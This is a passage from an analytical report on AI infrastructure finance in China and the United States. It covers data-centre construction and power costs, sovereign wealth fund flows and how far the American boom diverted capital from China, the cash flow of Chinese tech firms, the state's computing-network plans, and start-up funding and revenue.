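Galaxy is also unusual. Edison's *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America's Stargate* notes that Envision supplies its own wind power and batteries, and warns against applying the estimate to all Chinese AI infrastructure. ChinaTalk's saving of about 40% is a safer guide to the average.

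Even a 40% saving on construction in China changes the national comparison only moderately. In ChinaTalk's American example, construction is about 40% of the combined cost of the building and the AI hardware. If the same share applies to Rhodium's $139 billion figure for China, about $56 billion goes into construction, and the same buildings would cost about $93 billion in the United States. At American construction prices, Chinese capex would then be $176 billion, or 22% of the American level instead of 17%.

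Electricity prices matter less than public discussion suggests. Power costs about 0.358 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab, compared with over 0.60 yuan (9 cents) in many large Chinese cities and about 0.80 yuan in Beijing, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). A 400-megawatt data centre running at full load all year would save around $125 million a year by paying Ulanqab's price instead of 0.60 yuan. Over three years, those savings would be less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion saved on construction in ChinaTalk's example. ChinaTalk treats electricity as a nearly negligible part of the total cost.

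A fast power connection is worth more than cheap electricity, because chips lose value while they sit unpowered. Moody's identifies power supply, transmission lines and connection times for new sites as growing limits on the AI boom. Chinese data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build and American ones 18 to 24, according to Világgazdaság. Everlyn and her colleagues found that China often delivers 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, largely without power constraints, labour shortages or public protests.

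Low building costs help explain why China has around half the data-centre capacity of the United States with about a sixth of the annual capex. At the end of 2025, China had 28 gigawatts and the United States had 52, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited by Caixin Global. SemiAnalysis counts 24 gigawatts in China and expects 56 in the United States by the end of 2026.

The comparison is limited because companies built this capacity over many years, and much of it serves websites, storage and ordinary business software. Gigawatts also measure electrical power, so two sites of equal size can hold very different amounts of compute. The IEA expects the United States to reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 and China to reach 67. China's capacity would rise from 54% to 67% of the American level, but the gap would widen from 24 gigawatts to 33.

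### Private investment

The widest gap cited between the two countries comes from Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, which put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of more than 23 to 1 (Fortune, 2026). These figures mainly track money that investors put into privately held AI companies. They do not measure spending on infrastructure such as data centres, which Google can pay for out of its profits without raising private investment.

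The ratio also understates Chinese funding because the state supplies much of it in other forms. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists government budgets, loans from state-dominated banks, state-backed venture funds and technology companies' own money as sources. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* notes that state guidance funds, which Chinese authorities set up to steer money into chosen industries, complicate the Stanford comparison. Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* points out that state capital has also gone into data centres and power grids.

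A single state-led fund for AI start-ups, worth $8.2 billion according to RAND, equals two-thirds of China's private AI investment in 2025, although the fund will presumably spend its money over several years. Private investment figures also leave out money raised by selling shares on a stock exchange. In August 2026 Alibaba planned to raise $10.2 billion this way for its AI strategy, almost as much as that 2025 total.

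State money would narrow the 23-to-1 ratio, but probably not close to parity. Rhodium expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips rather than on the companies that develop the leading models. The capital spending ratio of five or six to one is more useful for comparing infrastructure.

### Idle data centres

SemiAnalysis' survey of over 1,000 facilities suggests that many Chinese data centres have empty space, but it also found a shortage of capacity suitable for AI. Two figures often cited as evidence that China wastes much of its spending are unconfirmed: that its data centres run at only 20–30% of capacity, and that developers have cancelled more than 100 projects.

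Those findings are compatible because China's data-centre industry developed by serving many small customers who each rented a few racks. Older sites are hard to use for AI, which needs far more power and cooling in one place. Everlyn and her colleagues attribute the overbuilding and high vacancy to this history. Empty space in an old telecom building is therefore weak evidence of whether ByteDance has enough compute.

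In July 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were taking up new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce, according to World Journal. ChinaTalk had earlier described many data centres as idle, blaming a lack of advanced chips and demand that had yet to arrive. RAND also blames a policy failure, the inefficient allocation of AI chips among companies.

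Weak demand has since become a less convincing explanation. Hindustan Times reports that some services from Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud business sell out within minutes, and that ByteDance's video model can take ten hours to produce a clip. Világgazdaság reports that prices for renting AI chips are rising. But Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* reports that a Communist Party publication warned in November 2026 about data centres without enough demand. These accounts could both be true if new AI sites are full while local projects elsewhere stand empty.

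The reason the space is empty matters more to the capital claim than the exact amount, because a developer with an unused building and no chips gains little from more construction money. Hindustan Times similarly argues that, across the industry, Chinese companies have been short of things to buy rather than of capital. Rhodium partly disagrees, finding that financing also limits new capital spending because revenue falls far short of the companies' plans.

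### Announced, committed and spent

Headlines often compare money companies have spent with money they only hope to spend. Companies can easily change the spending plans they announce. A signed lease or construction contract commits them to pay, although the payments may be years away. Of the three, the capital expenditure in their published accounts is the closest to money already spent.

The $500 billion that Stargate's founders announced is far more than the estimated cost of its flagship campus in Abilene. The campus has about 820 megawatts of capacity for its computers, according to Tom's Hardware, within a site planned for 1.2 gigawatts. At OpenAI's price of $100 billion for a 5-gigawatt campus, a 1.2-gigawatt site would cost about $24 billion, or about 5% of the announced sum. Stargate has other sites, so its total spending is higher.

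OpenAI's plans have both grown and shrunk since it dropped the Abilene expansion. Hindustan Times reported that in July 2026 Nvidia was in talks to underwrite $250 billion of a new data centre for OpenAI that would cost more than $500 billion. Those talks were not a commitment or spending, and counting the new project alongside Stargate would double the announced total without adding any working chips.

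American companies have also committed to $1.2 trillion in leases, by Moody's count, of which more than $820 billion had not yet begun. The companies will owe most of that $820 billion even if their plans change, so it is a better guide to future capacity than Stargate's headline figure. It should not be added to 2026 capex, because the payments stretch over many years.

Some headlines about Chinese spending are also inflated. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a state plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in data centres over five years, but officials had already given that figure in January 2025 (Trivium China, 2026). Commitments are more informative here too. By the end of 2025 Ulanqab had signed contracts for 84 data-centre projects worth over 500 billion yuan, according to Toyo Keizai's *｢AIデータセンター｣が中国･内モンゴルの草原地帯に集積する背景*. Nationwide, SemiAnalysis counts about 20 gigawatts of projects with delivery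 dates and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced, in addition to the 24 gigawatts already delivered.

In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reported capex of 132 billion yuan, or about $20 billion, according to Caixin Global. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported $108 billion. The Chinese companies therefore spent 18% as much as the American ones, almost exactly the ratio in Moody's full-year forecast. These totals exclude two very large spenders, ByteDance in China and Amazon in the United States.

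Chinese companies can also exceed what they announce. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, though Hindustan Times suggested the chip shortage might put that target out of reach. Alibaba's capex was 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, and another 68 billion in the following quarter. That is already half the promised amount, although some of it went to things other than AI. At the latest quarter's pace, Alibaba's capex would pass 380 billion yuan by about March 2027, nearly a year early.

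## Has the American boom drawn foreign capital away from China?

State-owned investors put nearly twice as much money into the United States in 2025 as in 2024, and less than half as much into China. Their investment in China fell by about 10 cents for each extra dollar they put into the United States, and the American AI boom probably caused only part of that fall. In 2026 the same kinds of investors put more money into both countries.

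### State-owned investors in 2025

State-owned investors are mainly sovereign wealth funds, which invest a government's savings, and public pension funds. They made 562 investments worth a record $278 billion in 2025, according to the *2026 Annual Report* (2026) by Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks their deals through public data and official reports. The United States received $131.8 billion, up from $68.9 billion in 2024, while investment in China fell from $10.3 billion to $4.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*.

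Diego Lopez, who runs Global SWF, wrote that "the big losers were emerging markets, especially China, India, Indonesia, and Saudi Arabia". He said the United States had benefited from spending on digital infrastructure, data centres and AI companies, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

Some of this foreign money pays for compute. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, partly from Abu Dhabi's MGX, and said it would use the money to expand its computing capacity. But the largest American deal of 2025 was unrelated to AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) put $28.8 billion into the buyout of the video game maker Electronic Arts.

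The American total of $131.8 billion probably includes some American money too. Global SWF counts US public pension funds as state-owned investors, and its totals include funds' domestic investments. Sovereign wealth funds supplied about two-thirds of the money, which leaves roughly $44 billion from pension funds. Much of that presumably came from Canada's large pension funds, but some probably came from US funds such as CalPERS, which invests for public employees in California.

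### Estimating the diversion ratio

Suppose that the American boom caused the whole fall in China. The diversion ratio is then China's loss divided by the American gain:

**$6.0 billion ÷ $62.9 billion ≈ 0.10**

Without the Electronic Arts buyout, the American gain falls to $34.1 billion and the ratio rises to about 0.18. Both ratios, with and without the buyout, are far below the ratio of 1 that OpenAI's "no third option" claim implies.

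The true ratio is probably lower, because the calculation attributes China's entire loss to the United States. China's 2024 total was also unusually high. Rai's *GCC sovereign wealth funds deployed $55bln in first nine months of 2024* reports that Gulf funds had put $9.5 billion into China in about a year, buying good assets at a discount while many Western investors were leaving. State-owned investment in China had already jumped by 333% in 2023, to $8.3 billion (The National, 2024). That implies only about $1.9 billion in 2022, so even the poor 2025 total was more than twice the 2022 level.

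Most of the extra money going to the US also came from funds that were investing more in total. Sovereign wealth funds raised their investment by 35% in 2025, to $179.3 billion. Emerging markets received 15% of the total, 28% less than in 2024, which works out at a combined drop of about $16 billion, only a quarter of the US increase. Europe and the developed economies of Asia and the Pacific received more than in 2024. A fund whose budget is growing can invest in an American data centre without giving up a Chinese investment.

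The $6.0 billion that China lost covers every industry. State-owned investors put $66 billion into "AI and digitalisation" worldwide in 2025, or 24% of everything they invested. If the same share of China's lost money would have gone to AI and digital companies, those companies lost $1.4 billion, and the ratio for them is about 0.02 (0.04 without Electronic Arts). This still overstates the loss to AI, because digitalisation includes much besides AI. Global SWF counts only $21 billion of state-owned investment in AI over six years.

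The ratio could also be higher than 0.10, for two reasons. First, investment in China might have grown in 2025 without the American boom. If it would have reached $12.3 billion, for example, China lost $8 billion and the ratio is 0.13. Second, the boom may have attracted much less than the full $62.9 billion. If it brought in only $20 billion but caused all of China's $6.0 billion loss, the ratio is 0.30. Therefore, 0.10 is an upper bound only if investment in China would otherwise have stayed level and the boom explains most of the American gain.

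A firmer limit on the loss is the $10.3 billion that state-owned investors put into the whole Chinese economy in 2024. Multiplying OpenAI's $175 billion by 0.10 gives a loss of $17.5 billion, which is more than these investors put into China that year.

### The recovery of 2026

In the first half of 2026, Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion. Almost half went to the United States and 17% to China, according to Semafor, a news site. China's share comes to about $9.2 billion.

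About two-thirds of that comes from ByteDance's agreement to sell Shanghai Moonton Technology, a games studio, to PIF's Savvy Games Group for $6 billion. Rai lists the sale among the half-year's largest transactions. Excluding it, Gulf funds put about $3.2 billion into China, or 7% of their remaining investment.

Global SWF also counted the deal before it was completed. The companies signed in March, but China's competition regulator did not clear the purchase until 29 October, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Arabia’s Savvy Games Gets Nod to Buy ByteDance’s Gaming Unit* (2026). In November, completion still depended on other conditions in the contract, according to 杨's *字节跳动出售沐瞳科技获市场监管总局批准，交易价格超 60 亿美元* (2026). The $6 billion in the half-year figures was an agreed price that Savvy may not yet have paid.

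ByteDance was restructuring to move resources into AI when it agreed to sell its games studio, Moonton, to a Saudi group, according to The New Indian Express' *TikTok owner ByteDance sells gaming unit to Saudi group*. The price would cover about 9% of the $70 billion that ByteDance may spend on capex. ByteDance gives up Moonton's future profits in return, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it will spend the cash on AI chips. Still, the sale could do more for Chinese AI than a foreign fund's purchase of existing shares in an AI company, which would give the company no cash.

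State funds' investment in mainland China and Hong Kong recovered in 2026 even without PIF's $6 billion purchase of Moonton. The funds invested $14.2 billion there in the first nine months, 190% more than in all of 2025, according to The Standard's *Sovereign wealth inflows to mainland China and HK surge 190pc*. Excluding Moonton, they invested $8.2 billion, two-thirds more than the roughly $4.9 billion invested in 2025. The United States attracted $132.4 billion over the same nine months, already more than in all of 2025, according to UA.News' *Sovereign funds invest $14.2 billion in China and Hong Kong*.

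| Period | United States | China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $82.9 billion | $8.3 billion | The National |
| 2024 | $68.9 billion | $10.3 billion | Gulf News |
| 2025 | $131.8 billion | $4.3 billion | Gulf News |
| January to September 2026 | $132.4 billion | $14.2 billion, including Hong Kong | UA.News |

If both countries kept up this pace to December, investment would be about $45 billion higher than in 2025 in the United States and about $14 billion higher in China, or $6 billion higher without Moonton. The calculation that gave a ratio of 0.10 for 2025 would then give one between −0.13 and −0.31. The change of sign suggests that investment in China varies from year to year for reasons other than the American boom, rather than that American data centres sent money there. The 2025 ratio is therefore probably a poor measure of diversion.

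The recovery may also have slowed. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026), Middle Eastern and North African funds, most of them from the Gulf, invested $102 billion in the nine months to September, with 45% going to the United States and 10%, or about $10 billion, to China and Hong Kong. Gulf funds had already invested $9 billion there by June, which leaves only about $1 billion for the third quarter, although the two counts cover slightly different groups of funds.

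Money could also become scarcer. The war between the United States and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have strained Gulf budgets, and Global SWF says state-owned investors' assets could fall for the first time since 2015. Funds with less to invest would have to choose between projects more often, so the diversion ratio could rise. That had not happened by September, when investment in both the United States and China was up.

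### Foreign state funds in Chinese AI

In August 2026, foreign state funds helped pay directly for Chinese AI infrastructure. Alibaba sold $10.2 billion of new shares and promised to spend all the net proceeds on AI, including chips, infrastructure and models, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba plans $10 billion Hong Kong share placement to fund AI spending* (2026). Investors placed orders for $28 billion. The Business Times' *Alibaba shares slide after US$10.2 billion AI share sale* reported that about 40% of the shares were to go to sovereign funds and "long-only" investors, who do not bet on falling prices. It also cited a person with knowledge of the sale who named the Qatari and Norwegian state funds among the buyers. Qatar's fund invested $600 million in China in total in the first nine months of the year, so it bought at most $600 million of the shares.

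Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion from a share sale in the same year. Investors evidently had enough money for both companies, although Alibaba had to offer a discount and its shares fell 9% the next trading day. The Business Times attributed the fall to investors' worries that each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company and that Alibaba might not be able to carry out its plans.

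Winston Ma, a former executive of China's sovereign wealth fund, said that state funds were "compartmentalising" the friction between the US and China. He thinks they can comply with the rules more easily when investing in Chinese cloud services, or in developers that let anyone download their models, than in restricted chip hardware. If he is right, the rules influence which Chinese AI companies get foreign money more than a shortage of capital does.

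Two Singaporean state investors, Temasek and GIC, moved in opposite directions. Temasek's exposure to China rose by 10 billion Singapore dollars ($7.7 billion) in its latest reporting period, and it committed to doubling its investment in AI, according to *Temasek lifts China exposure by $7.7b, commits to doubling AI bet*. Higher share prices may account for some of that rise, but Temasek also bought into the July share listing of Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese maker of optical components. GIC reduced the Asia-Pacific share of its portfolio from 28% to 22% between March 2024 and March 2026, while the share in the Americas grew from 44% to 53%. Price changes alone would explain that shift only if its American assets had outperformed its Asia-Pacific ones by about 53%, so GIC probably moved money as well.

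### The longer trend

GIC's figures come from *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), an annual review by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), the funds' own association. The review covers the direct investments that sovereign wealth funds disclose and leaves out most of their listed shares. The US received about 28% of these investments by value in 2021 and over 41% in 2025.

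The review measures how concentrated the funds are in a few countries with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each country's share of the total. If one country received everything, the index would be 1. If ten countries received equal amounts, it would be 0.1. The index rose from 0.110 in 2021 to 0.192 in 2025, which is equivalent to going from an equal split among about nine countries to an equal split among about five.

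The index squares each share, so large shares count the most. The American share contributed about 0.078 to the index in 2021 (0.28 × 0.28) and 0.168 in 2025 (0.41 × 0.41). That 0.090 increase exceeds the rise in the whole index, so the funds spread the rest of their money slightly more evenly than before. As IFSWF points out, the American share can also rise while investment elsewhere holds steady or grows, as long as the total grows. Rising prices for American assets also increase the American share.

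The timing does not fit AI as the main explanation. About 70% of the rise in the index came between 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. China fell from second among the funds' destinations in 2018 to thirteenth in 2022. It rose to fifth in 2024, when American AI spending was already growing fast, then dropped to twelfth in 2025.

The 2025 figures fit the AI explanation better. The index rose from 0.136 in 2024 to 0.192 in 2025, excluding a $24 billion purchase of development rights for a new city in Egypt that distorted the 2024 figure. The number of deals worldwide for data centres, hardware and the power to run them also grew, from 11 to 23. Yet technology as a whole has stayed close to a quarter of the value of the funds' direct investments since 2018, apart from a peak in 2021. If AI had been the main attraction of the United States, technology's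 share should have grown along with the American share.

IFSWF also compares the index with a measure of geopolitical risk based on newspaper articles. The two have moved closely together since 2021, but the review draws no causal conclusion from eight annual figures. Besides the AI buildout, it lists strong American share prices, a rising dollar, energy subsidies and legal certainty as attractions of investing in the US.

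### China's economy and promises to Washington

Investors would have had reasons to avoid China even without American data centres. The Western investors leaving in 2024 were reacting to tighter regulation, volatile markets and a slowing economy. The Standard reported that CNBC attributed the fall in sovereign investment in 2025 to geopolitical tension and doubts about China's economic prospects.

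A 2025 survey suggests that state funds saw these as reasons to be cautious more than reasons to leave. Invesco's *China re-emerges as a strategic priority for sovereign investors* reports that a significant majority of sovereign wealth funds expected to raise their Chinese allocations over the next five years. While 78% thought China's technology sectors would become globally competitive, only 48% expected the country to shift successfully from exports to consumer spending. The funds also worried about the property market and local government debt. Invesco manages money for such clients and recommends specialist managers for China, so it stands to gain if they invest more there. But the 2026 recovery is consistent with the funds' answers.

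Politics may explain part of the American gain. Saudi Arabia has promised to invest $1 trillion in the United States, Abu Dhabi $1.4 trillion and Qatar $500 billion. According to *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (Martin, 2026), the seven largest Gulf funds more than doubled their American investments in 2025, to $70 billion. Investment in Electronic Arts, the video game company, could account for up to four-fifths of the increase. At $70 billion a year, the funds would need about 40 years to invest the promised $2.9 trillion on their own.

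Lopez told Martin that it was unclear how much of the money was due to President Trump's policies and how much to opportunities in fields such as AI. If a fund buys an American games company to please the White House, it may have less left to invest in China, but American spending on data centres would not be the cause.

### Outbound investment rules and venture capital

American investors face their own legal barrier, the US Treasury's outbound investment rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025. The rules prohibit Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and in certain Chinese chip and quantum computing companies. Americans must report some investments in developers of smaller models. The rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares.

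The rules bind American venture capital firms and pension funds, but generally not a Gulf or Singaporean fund that invests its own money. They therefore cannot directly explain why Gulf funds changed course in 2025. They may have influenced those funds indirectly, since a fund that wants American deals may avoid Chinese companies that Washington distrusts. Separately, Americans could not buy shares in Alibaba's August sale because the company had not registered the offering under US securities law.

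Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, so their money matters more to AI developers than to data centres. American venture capital firms were once important in China. CSET found that US investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period, though some of it came from other investors in the same rounds.

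Much of American investors' retreat from China came before the data centre boom. Sequoia Capital, a prominent Californian venture firm, announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business. President Biden ordered the outbound investment rules two months later, about a year and a half before Stargate was announced. Political pressure and the expected rules are more plausible causes than competition from American data centres for the same money.

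By Stanford's count, private investment in Chinese AI rose by a third in 2025, from $9.3 billion to $12.4 billion, while the American figure more than doubled, growing by $177 billion. These totals combine domestic and foreign investors, so foreign investors could have withdrawn from China while Chinese investors more than replaced their money.

Some American investors still wanted to back Chinese AI founders. In 2025 the Californian firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, which had Chinese founders and later moved to Singapore, and the Treasury asked whether the deal fell under US outbound investment rules. Beijing later blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. Venture investors make most of their money when a company is sold or lists its shares, so Beijing's decision gave foreign firms a new reason to hesitate over Chinese start-ups.

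## Does China's buildout need foreign money?

China's largest technology companies can pay for most of their data centres without foreign investors. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu covered about nine-tenths of their capital spending with cash from their own businesses. The start-ups that develop AI models depend much more on outside investors, which is risky because their revenue is low.

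### Paying out of profits

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capex. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises a Rhodium Group report. The three companies spent 208 billion yuan on capex in the first half of 2026, so their businesses must have brought in roughly 192 billion yuan after running costs, enough to cover 92% of that spending. The rest had to come from reserves, loans or investors.

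Alibaba's position is weaker. Its free cash flow was minus 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, according to Qazinform's *Alibaba prices HK$80 billion new share placement to fund AI expansion*, and minus 34.5 billion in the September quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Its capex over those six months was about 118 billion yuan, and cash from its businesses covered only a third of that. Data centres are only part of the cause. Caixin Global notes that competition in food delivery and fast retail has also cut into Alibaba's margins.

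Alibaba raised $10.2 billion by selling shares in August, which covered most of the $11.8 billion gap. It said that about 60% of the proceeds would go to computing infrastructure and the rest to AI data centres and cloud upgrades. Alibaba had other ways to raise the money. Moody's found that Chinese cloud companies hold sizeable net cash reserves and have borrowed cautiously so far, which leaves them room to issue bonds.

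ByteDance, the largest spender, earns much of its money from advertising, and AI has increased that income. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, reports that AI tools made short video dramas so cheap that studios released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025. The studios then bought advertisements on ByteDance's app Douyin to find viewers. Wallstreetcn, the news site that published the article, put ByteDance's profit for the first half of 2026 at $20 billion, on revenue of $120 billion.

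At that rate ByteDance would earn $40 billion in the year, less than the $70 billion it may spend on capex. But profit understates the cash available, because each year's profit is reduced by part of the cost of equipment bought earlier. ByteDance can probably pay for most of its plan itself and borrow the rest.

American companies need outside money too. Five of the largest raised $163 billion of net debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, according to Bianews. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that five American hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. American companies can borrow on better terms than Chinese ones because, according to Moody's, they have access to deeper bond markets and investors value their shares more highly.

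### Domestic savings and the state

China has plenty of money to lend. It saves over 40% of its GDP, more than twice the American share. Rhodium's estimate of 932 billion yuan for AI infrastructure spending in 2026 is less than 2% of a year's saving. China also saves more than it invests at home and lends or invests the difference abroad. By official Chinese figures, that surplus was about $420 billion in 2024, three times Rhodium's estimate. China can therefore lose some foreign investment and still have enough money for data centres, provided the savings reach the companies that build them.

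Capital controls keep most household savings inside China. A Chinese citizen can normally buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year, and companies need official clearance to invest abroad. Most families therefore keep their money in Chinese banks, property or shares. The government owns the largest banks and can press them to lend to industries it favours. The controls can also deter foreign investors who fear they will have trouble taking their money out.

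The state's share of AI investment is largest in hardware. In 2026, state funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in China's AI industry, according to Bianews. In chips and servers, state investors supplied 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. These percentages appear to describe investment in companies rather than the companies' own capital spending, so they do not mean that the state pays for 61% of China's data centres. The state telecom operators, which have a third of the country's data-centre capacity, add to the state's share of data centres and can borrow easily from state banks.

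China saves a lot, but Beijing may not direct the money well. Logan Wright (2026) argues in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that the country's financial and fiscal systems have become less efficient at sustaining growth, which makes the economy more dependent on exports. Wright is a partner at Rhodium Group and also worked on its AI financing report. If he is right, much of China's saving goes to projects that earn little, and AI companies have to compete with indebted local governments for the rest. But AI infrastructure needs such a small share of total savings that Beijing should be able to find the money if it makes this a priority.

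### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would run most of the data centres and link them into one network by 2028. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The money would come mainly from government debt, including bonds with terms of over ten years, and from state investment funds. Bank loans and private capital would provide additional funding.

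Bloomberg relied on unnamed people who said the plan was at an early stage. Avcioglu (2026) noted in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* that neither the economic planning agency nor the finance ministry had announced such a programme.

An official figure given on 31 July was twice as large. A spokesperson for the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said computing networks were expected to receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The spokesperson added that such development "relies mainly on enterprise investment", whereas Bloomberg's sources had described a plan that relied mainly on government debt. Xinhua does not mention the special bonds or the 80% requirement.

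The two figures may be compatible, because Bloomberg's excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the official one evidently includes companies, some of them state-owned. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan in 2026 and more than 1.2 trillion in 2027. If those forecasts are right and the definitions are similar, companies will spend over half of the official five-year total of 4 trillion yuan in two years. The official figure may therefore consist mostly of spending that would have happened anyway.

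China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reported in September that the leadership had formally adopted the network in April as one of six national infrastructure priorities. China had by then built more than 70 data links between computing hubs and other important regions, and officials had approved 17 regional nodes. The final mix of public and private money remains unclear, but neither version of the plan depends on foreign investors. If the 80% requirement takes effect, the supply of Chinese chips would limit the plan more than the supply of funds.

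### Start-ups

Young AI companies have no advertising or shopping business to pay their bills. Banks are wary of lending to them because they lose money and own little that a bank could sell if they failed. These companies therefore pay for most of their research and computing by selling shares.

Before 2018, foreign venture capital played a major role in Chinese technology, including the early growth of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Government-backed funding has grown since. Tng and George (2026) found in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* that total venture investment in China was still below its 2021 peak in May 2026, but that AI companies were getting a growing share of it.

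China's leading AI developers, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, together raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to Bianews. Zhipu raised about $558 million and MiniMax about $619 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January. Those listings supplied less than 5% of the total, so later fundraising must have been far larger.

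| Company | Fundraising in 2026 | Some of the known investors | Annualised revenue, summer 2026 | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $558 million listing, and more later | Tencent | $1.6–1.8 billion | 46 |
| MiniMax | $619 million listing | Alibaba, Tencent, Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | $0.8 billion | – |
| Moonshot | Several private rounds, one of about $2 billion | Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan, Meituan's venture fund | $1 billion | 50 |
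| DeepSeek | First outside round, with a target of $3–4 billion | A state chip fund, as planned lead investor | $0.5–1 billion | 163 |

The published totals do not separate foreign money from Chinese money, but some foreign investors clearly took part. Chen reports in *For Gulf investors, China is becoming more than a portfolio bet* that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund, was one of MiniMax's cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing. Fortune (2026) reported that HongShan, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, backs Moonshot. HongShan has long invested money from abroad. A listing can also bring American investors back, since the US outbound investment rules mostly exempt listed shares.

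The largest Chinese technology companies are also important backers. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups known as the AI tigers and Alibaba in three of them, according to WireScreen (2026), a company that traces corporate ownership. Both investors develop competing models. WireScreen also traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of which appears directly on its share register. The national pension fund accounts for 7.4%.

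NeuronFeed, a site that tracks AI funding, reports that a state chip fund planned to lead DeepSeek's first outside round and that Meituan's venture fund led Moonshot's $2 billion round. If those entries are correct, Chinese investors led or planned to lead two of the year's most prominent funding rounds.

This money could disappear quickly. Fortune (2026) described a listed Chinese AI developer that investors at times valued at over HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), although its revenue the year before was $106 million. The developer's shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3.

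The lower a start-up's valuation, the more of the company it must sell to raise the same amount. Moonshot's valuation rose from $10 billion in January to $50 billion in August. To raise $2 billion, it would have to sell 20% of the company at the January valuation, but only 4% at the August one. If a start-up needs new money every few months and its valuation is low, its founders and early backers could become unwilling to give up any more of the company.

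Wright considers this the main weakness of Chinese AI finance. In Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026), he said that the funding gap would make it much harder for leading Chinese developers to grow sustainably. They will depend on a favourable stock market, which has historically been hard to count on in China. He also thinks the government is unlikely to fund these developers directly, even though it has helped pay for hardware, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*. WireScreen's findings on Moonshot suggest that state money already reaches developers through funds and partnerships, but those stakes are small compared with what a developer needs for computing.

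### Many users, little revenue

Wright told Investor's Business Daily that China is short of both compute and funding, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese site. He argued that if Chinese AI developers' revenue stays around $11 billion a year, a large data centre expansion will be hard to justify even with strong state support.

The revenue gap between Chinese and US AI companies is well established. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhodium found almost the same ratio for seven companies, comparing $10.7 billion in annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) with more than $100 billion. Both comparisons leave out most of what ByteDance and Alibaba earn from AI beyond directly selling access to their models.

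The companies have many users, but 张's summary of the Epoch AI report shows that they make little profit from them. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million users a month. About 6% of the users of MiniMax's apps paid in the first nine months of 2025, and the apps' gross margin was only 4.7%. A similar share of ChatGPT's users paid, about 5%, but American prices are higher. ChatGPT Plus starts at $20 a month, while a standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan ($8).

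Chinese businesses also spend little. Their IT budgets total less than a tenth of what American companies spend on software, according to Hindustan Times, although China's economy is two-thirds the size of America's. Alibaba competes with about a dozen other cloud providers in what The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* calls a race to the bottom on prices. Many developers look for customers abroad, where 19 of the 23 top-earning Chinese AI apps made most of their revenue in 2025, according to The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025).

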